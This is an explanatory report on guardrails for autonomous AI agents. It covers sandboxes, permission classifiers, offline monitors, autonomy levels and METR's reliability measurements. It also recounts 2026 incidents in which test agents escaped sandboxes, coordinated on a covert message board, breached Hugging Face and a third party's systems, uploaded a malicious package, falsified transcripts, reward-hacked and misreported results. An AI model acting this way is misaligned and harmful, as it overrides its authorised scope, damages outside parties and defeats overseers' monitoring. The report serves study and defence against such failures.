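# Can AI agents be trusted to work without human supervision? Guardrails for agentic systems in 2025 and 2026

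## What is an AI agent, and what is a guardrail?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents by their ability to direct their own process and use of tools, rather than follow a script that fixes both in advance.

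A guardrail is any measure that prevents, blocks, detects or limits harmful actions by an agent. Guardrails range from the way a developer trains a model to the backup that restores a deleted file, and they act at different moments. The easiest way to see when each one acts is to follow one task from start to finish.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a small company's program for printing monthly invoices crashes, and an employee asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it.

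The harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits, puts the user's request into a longer text called the prompt before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the prompt contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, the available tools, a description of which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the folder it is working in and, at the end, the user's message. Each item has a role that marks its priority, and instructions from the system and the developer rank above those from the user.

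The model then responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request for one action such as running a command or sending a message. In the invoice case, the first tool call would probably be to run the program and capture the error. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The output points to a line in a file, so the next tool call reads that file. The fault turns out to be a customer record with no address. The next call edits the code, and the one after that runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the loop repeats. It ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

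A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, and the main product is usually the changed code on the user's machine, with the closing message only a report on it. The prompt grows with every round. When it nears the maximum length the model can handle, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, which may leave out instructions the employee gave early on.

In this design, the model produces text requesting an action, and the harness carries it out. This separation is important for safety because other software, or a person, can step in before each request is executed, and most guardrails operate at that point.

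### Where each guardrail acts

Training shapes the model's behaviour before the employee types anything. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause rather than assume. A model trained this way might stop and ask whether the invoice program should skip customers without an address or print their invoices anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment, roughly the model's tendency to act as its developer and user intend, as the main defence against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. Training changes how likely the model is to make a bad request, but it does not make any action impossible.

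System instructions are text in the prompt, and they can set specific rules, such as "never open the customer database" or "flag any expense above $100." They have the same weakness as training, because they work only if the model follows them. In Codex, the harness describes the file and network limits to the model, and a separate mechanism enforces them.

That mechanism is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for this part of Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. In the default mode for local work, the agent can read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands there. In a stricter mode, the agent can only read files without approval, while the loosest mode removes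 the limits. Programs that the agent starts inherit its limits, so a test runner cannot write to a folder that is closed to the agent. However, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own guardrails.

Permissions determine what an agent can access. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs the program's source code and perhaps a few made-up customer records, but not the password to the live database. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restricts Codex when its own staff use it. OpenAI allows the agent to reach some internet destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also enforces settings that individual users cannot override.

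A runtime monitor automatically checks an agent's actions, either before each one takes effect (live) or afterwards (offline). Live monitors often rely on a classifier, a model that sorts text or actions into categories such as allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's coding agent. Reading a file needs no check, and neither does an edit inside the project folder, because version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code, lets the user review the edit later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It first gives a fast yes or no, and if it flags the action, it checks again using a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It sees the user's messages and the requested actions but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic withholds so that the agent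 cannot persuade it to approve an action. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user to step in. Any such check can flag a harmless action (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

Human approval happens at the same point in the loop. A person confirms actions one at a time or approves a whole plan before work starts. Software is taking over part of this role. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Codex has an optional counterpart that sends requests at the sandbox boundary to a separate reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the boundary stays the same.

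An offline monitor reviews a session after it ends. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that reads both the tool calls and the model's reasoning, then sends suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can alert someone that the invoice agent mailed out a customer list, but it cannot prevent the mailing. It has the entire session to work from, while a live check has to judge each action before knowing what comes next.

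The remaining guardrails are shutdown and recovery. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, and found a pause or stop control in 20 of them. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. A developer can also withdraw a whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company did this during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, after the model showed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. Recovery depends on what the agent did. Version control can restore the old invoice program and a backup can restore the database, but a sent email can't be recalled.

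Production safeguards are the guardrails a developer runs on its released products. Developers often switch them off during pre-release testing to measure everything a model can do, so each test result applies to a particular combination of model and guardrails.

### Five levels of autonomy

An agent's designers decide how often a person is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. The table applies this scale to the invoice program.

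| Level | User's role | How the repair goes | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee hunts for the fault; the agent explains an error or suggests code on request | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work; the agent searches the code while the employee checks customer records | Edits the plan, takes over the agent's part at any time |
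| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which repair the employee prefers | Comments, pauses, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a signature on a consequential step | Approves or refuses at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent repairs and installs the program | Reads the log, can use an emergency off-switch |

Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to rate risk inside companies, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and to the levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues add the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action sits low on the scale, while a program that can only call a calculator sits high if it runs all day in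 the background with nobody watching.

The Index uses these levels to compare three kinds of product. Chat agents (12 of the 30) mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out a set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents (5) operate at levels 4 and 5. After sending a request to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, a user has no ready way to steer it until it finishes. Enterprise agents (13) change level over their lifetime. An employee assembles the workflow by hand, at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent then runs at levels 3 to 5 when a new email or a change in a database triggers it.

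Staufer and colleagues found that guardrails also differ between these types of agent. Command-line agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Platforms for building enterprise agents generally offered guardrails as options for the customer to set up. The categories are rough. ChatGPT Agent, which the Index counts as a chat product, ranges from level 2 to level 4, and its users may not foresee which request will lead to real actions on a website. Defaults have also changed since the Index closed. Claude Code is now closer to level 4 than it was when users confirmed each command, because the classifier answers most permission requests.

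The Index's level 5 measures how little the user can intervene, not how intelligent the agent is, so a designer can produce a level 5 agent simply by leaving out the controls. Other scales use "fully autonomous" in a more demanding sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is compatible with the Index's ratings because level 5 requires only that the user has little ability to intervene.

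### Three things "trust" can mean

An employee who trusts the agent with the invoice program may be relying on it to do the work correctly, to stay within its authority, or to resist outsiders. An agent can do one of these and fail at another.

Correctness means that the agent does the task properly. In an example from Anthropic's engineers on testing agents, an agent that reports a flight as booked has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The invoice agent could report success after making the program silently skip every customer without an address. It could also rewrite the failing test so that the test passes. That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Researchers often report an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the agent completes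 at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

An agent can do good work and still exceed its authority. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a program, and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, an agent ran into a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials it could use. If the invoice agent had done the same and used a password it found to repair the live database, it would have exceeded its authority, even though the repair might have been flawless.

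Resistance to outsiders concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will serve someone other than its user. An email in the user's inbox might contain an instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. A coding agent might encounter such an instruction in the documentation of a library it looks up.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and they match these meanings fairly well. Prompt injection lets an outsider influence the agent. An overeager agent, or a misaligned one pursuing a goal of its own, exceeds what the user authorised. Honest mistakes fit more than one meaning, since an agent that wrongly assumes a shared resource is a private test copy has got a fact wrong and has also touched something without permission.

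A guardrail built for one of these purposes may do nothing for another. Good tests would catch the skipped customers but not the borrowed password. A sandbox limits the damage from both hijacked and overeager agents, but it doesn't stop a wrong calculation inside the project folder. In Claude Code, that edit skips the classifier because the user can review it later through version control. The classifier checks the actions that do reach it for danger and missing authorisation, not for arithmetic errors. A separate filter scans incoming text for planted instructions, but it doesn't catch the agent's own errors. Developers also report on these problems separately. For example, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's respect for its authorised scope and its robustness to prompt injection as two findings, and an improvement in one is weak evidence about the other.

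### What makes a guardrail adequate

Whether guardrails are good enough depends on the stakes, whether the action can be undone, and how quickly someone would notice that it went wrong. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines the first two factors. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 because restoring a backup can't undo a leak.

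Feng and colleagues similarly match their levels to the stakes. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for tasks made up of many small decisions where an error does little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and see a use for it mainly where a closed environment contains the consequences or where a person's intervention would make the result worse. A sandboxed agent at level 5 can therefore be safer than an agent at level 3 with access to the payroll system.

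How quickly someone notices a mistake gets less attention, but it matters more as agents run for longer. Persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, and an unattended agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. The employee would know the same morning if the repaired invoice program crashed again, but if it undercharged every customer by two percent, the company might not find out until the end of the year. Restoring the old version of the code would not recover the lost money.

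## How reliably do agents finish long tasks?

An agent working alone on a long task has to get through hundreds of actions without correction. The usual measure of how well agents do this is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. In METR's latest results, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models reach up to 27 hours at 50 percent success on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

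The figure of 27 hours at 50 percent success does not mean that a manager can leave an agent unchecked for more than three working days, partly because of what the hours measure and partly because a 50 percent success rate means that half the attempts fail.

### What the hours refer to

To measure how long a task an agent can finish, METR first times people on the same tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line showing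 the agent's chance of success, which falls from near 100 percent for short tasks towards zero for long ones. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80 percent.

The hours refer to human work and measure a task's difficulty. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Many small jobs don't add up to a long task. METR would call a thousand one-hour mathematics problems a one-hour task done a thousand times. The contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

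By this measure, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be as low as about 12 hours or as high as 62.

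The data are weakest for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

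### From 50 percent success to 99 percent

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Over 300 steps, the chance falls to about 5 percent. To finish 100 steps with 99 percent reliability, the agent would have to get no more than about one step in 10,000 wrong.

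The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time horizons in 2025. He proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, with the hours again measured in human work. The 50 percent horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail at a rate of about 2.5 percent per hour, and its chance of completing a task of *t* hours would be 0.5 raised to the power *t*/27. It would have an 80 percent chance of completing a task of 8.7 hours and a 99 percent chance of completing one of about 23.5 minutes.

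METR's measurements suggest that Ord's model overestimates the length of tasks that agents can finish reliably. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's finding that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, while Ord's model would predict 44 minutes from the 50 percent horizon. For OpenAI's earlier o3, which had a 50 percent horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, the model predicts about 30 minutes and METR measured 20.

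Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve, which is standard in survival analysis, has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if *k* equals 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, and *k* was significantly below 1 for every model.

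If two agents both succeed 50 percent of the time on 27-hour tasks, the one with a falling failure rate will do better on longer tasks and worse on shorter ones than the one with a constant rate. On a task of 108 hours, four times the horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 6 percent of the time, and one with *k* at 0.6 would succeed 20 percent of the time. The table applies both models to METR's 27-hour horizon.

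| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The bottom row is much less certain than the others. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". The Weibull curve is also hard to trust at that level because, with Ord's *k* of about 0.37 for people, a skilled contractor with a 27-hour horizon would fail one in a hundred tasks that take about one second. METR publishes no 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It does expect the trend at high reliability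 to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent.

Giving agents shorter tasks may help less than the table implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. If so, splitting a half-hour task into fifteen two-minute pieces won't make each piece much safer, and the agent will have fifteen pieces to complete instead of one.

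### When an agent can repair its mistakes

The 37 percent figure applies only if the first wrong step is fatal, and often it isn't. In the invoice example, the agent returns to its code when a test fails. Suppose the agent still gets one step in a hundred wrong but finds and repairs nine out of ten of these errors. Then only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

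An agent can fix a mistake only if it can detect it. It would notice a crash, but probably not a two percent undercharge. An agent's failure rate therefore depends on how much feedback it gets from its environment, and a rate measured on tasks with good tests will be too low for tasks without them.

Hamilton's falling failure rate may be partly an effect of averaging over different kinds of task, so it doesn't necessarily show that agents improve as they work through a task. Suppose each kind of task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. The average success rate would drop steeply at first, because agents fail the hard kinds early, and then level off, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy kinds. The combined failure rate would fall even though no agent became more reliable during any task.

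### The same task, six times

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

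This is encouraging for someone who gives an agent the same kind of work every week, since they can learn which jobs it handles. But a single success is weaker evidence than it seems. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were inconsistent, then after completing a task once, it would fail the next attempt about one time in six. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten will pass all six runs more than half the time, so a task in METR's "always" group could have a success rate of 90 percent or 99 percent.

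Running the agent again after a failure helps only with tasks it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. If a perfect check caught every failure and GPT-5 had up to four attempts, its success rate on these tasks would rise from 50 percent to about 65 percent. The rate could never exceed two-thirds, because GPT-5 fails the remaining third of the tasks every time.

### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored automatically, but most jobs are messier. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. Horizons also vary between fields. When METR extended the method beyond software, agents that had to operate a computer by looking at the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software.

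OpenAI has reported how well its agents do the work its own researchers give them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November a second OpenAI report under the same title gave success rates. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days while failing more than half of those that take a few hours. But a success rate of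 46 percent puts the 50 percent horizon for this work at a few hours at most, far below 27 hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is even wider at higher reliability. He uses benchmark scores to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. His reconstruction is probably too high, since METR's own figure two months later was 27 hours at only 50 percent success. Using the 4 to 9 hours in the table instead would reduce the gap to between 20 and 45 times. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, an 80 percent horizon of minutes gives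 little reason to leave an agent unsupervised all day.

The results are similar for office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for employees.

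### When an agent reports success

When an agent reports that it failed, the user loses some time and does the job another way. A failure does more damage when the agent's closing message is confident, because a user who wasn't watching has little other evidence of the result.

Some of these messages are honest mistakes. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled about the models, because it didn't mention the faulty setup.

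METR has also found deliberate misconduct by agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and judged that they could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but not robust ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. These included lying to users, erasing evidence and breaking out of sandboxes. Some runs on long tasks that appeared successful turned out to be reward hacking.

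Cheating of this kind can also inflate the time horizons, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a success. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it corrects the scores. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Companies that leave an agent to work overnight usually don't run comparable checks on its work.

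Retries make false successes more likely when the test is imperfect. Suppose an agent can't do a task, but 5 percent of its failed attempts pass the test anyway. If the harness restarts the agent until an attempt passes, with a limit of ten attempts, the risk of a false success rises from 5 percent to 40 percent. Automatic retries are a reasonable way to use an unreliable agent, but they need a test that rarely passes failed work.

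### The comparison with skilled people

Defenders of autonomous agents can reply that these standards are unfair, because people fail at long tasks too and nobody expects 99 percent reliability from a freelance programmer. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same METR coding and optimisation tasks. METR also has evidence that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and current agents can complete versions that would take a person weeks.

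The reply is correct for this kind of work. If a good test exists, a failed attempt uses some computing time, so an agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful. The human advantage that Ord found is also limited, because people with the same 50 percent horizon as agents would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

Agents perform much worse on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks, though, and METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR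 expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish, because the work is as hard for researchers to check as it is for employers.

The contractors who set the standard were also working on unfamiliar tasks in projects they didn't know. An employer deciding whether to hand over a job usually compares the agent with someone who has done it for years and will probably report problems. Epoch applied that tougher comparison, and one task, basic chart-making, passed. Hong and colleagues dropped it from their test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

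## What happened when agents left their test environments in 2026?

METR found in early 2026 that agents sometimes broke out of sandboxes to finish hard tasks. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and companies on the internet. All the agents were working on tests of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack outsiders. In these tests, an agent typically has to retrieve a secret piece of data, called the flag, from a target system.

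### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But all the agents installed software packages from the same internal store, and they used it to make contact with each other and get out of their sandboxes.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it to training runs in the spring. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which needed a protein database, reasoned that other agents might have it and left a note in the store asking for it. From May 13 more agents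 found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. The staff who investigated found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

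The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the store offline late on July 4. This time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that the agents had administrator control. They shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness and set up a clean copy. Cyber testing resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), agents reached the internet again.

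Scanning a network looks much like normal work in a hacking test, which probably made the June alert easy to discount. The responders had also seen the message board, but OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or of the significance of agents communicating. The repairs therefore fixed a software flaw and left the agents' behaviour unchanged. While the board was open, OpenAI had also trained the research model responsible for most of the later attack. The clean copy of the store erased the old messages, but not whatever the model had learned from that period.

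OpenAI has since reversed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the next few days. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They attribute about 95 percent of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and the rest to OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

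OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others developed rules for vetoing or pausing a plan. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached.

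On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

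When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An alert exposed the agents on July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

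### What drove OpenAI's agents

OpenAI found that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible, though some may be solvable. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into by the method the task requires.

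The agents' persistence, a trait that helps with long tasks, made this worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working and to collaborate with other agents, and it gave some agents in this test far more room to reason than its products allow. The agents rarely gave up, and they kept searching after the permitted routes had run out. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the board.

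Training had also rewarded shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the page had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time on it and was also rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

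OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own evidence suggests that the contributing factors were not unusual, although the scale certainly was. Impossible tasks had appeared by accident in training in May, and agents had responded by probing the store and leaving notes. OpenAI also says reward hacking is present in all current frontier models.

The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 percent mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but they fit the messages on the board. Within hours of opening the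 board, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They kept looking for another way because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents joined the attack largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the credentials. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined it.

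### Whether the records can be trusted

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, which investigators need to establish what happened. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found that agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts it reviewed, about 7 percent, so that parts of them did not match what had happened.

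Both statements could be true if OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log after the event, since METR found no successful case of that either. But a false entry misleads anyone who reads it, even if the log is never changed afterward, so OpenAI's statement is more reassuring than is justified by METR's evidence.

The damage appears to have been small. All the alterations METR found were minor and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But METR warns that its search missed some cases and that subtler ones would have been harder to spot. It had too much material to read by hand, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

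### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By July 24, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on July 30. A fourth came to light in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. It was in a group of runs that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

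The four incidents cover seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

The earliest case dates from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed, as did seven further attempts. It then broke into an unrelated third party's machine and read one person's private information.

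Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the runs. After failing to get the flag from its fictional target, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It looked for a phone number to register an account, and then for money to pay for one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later decided that it was in a simulation.

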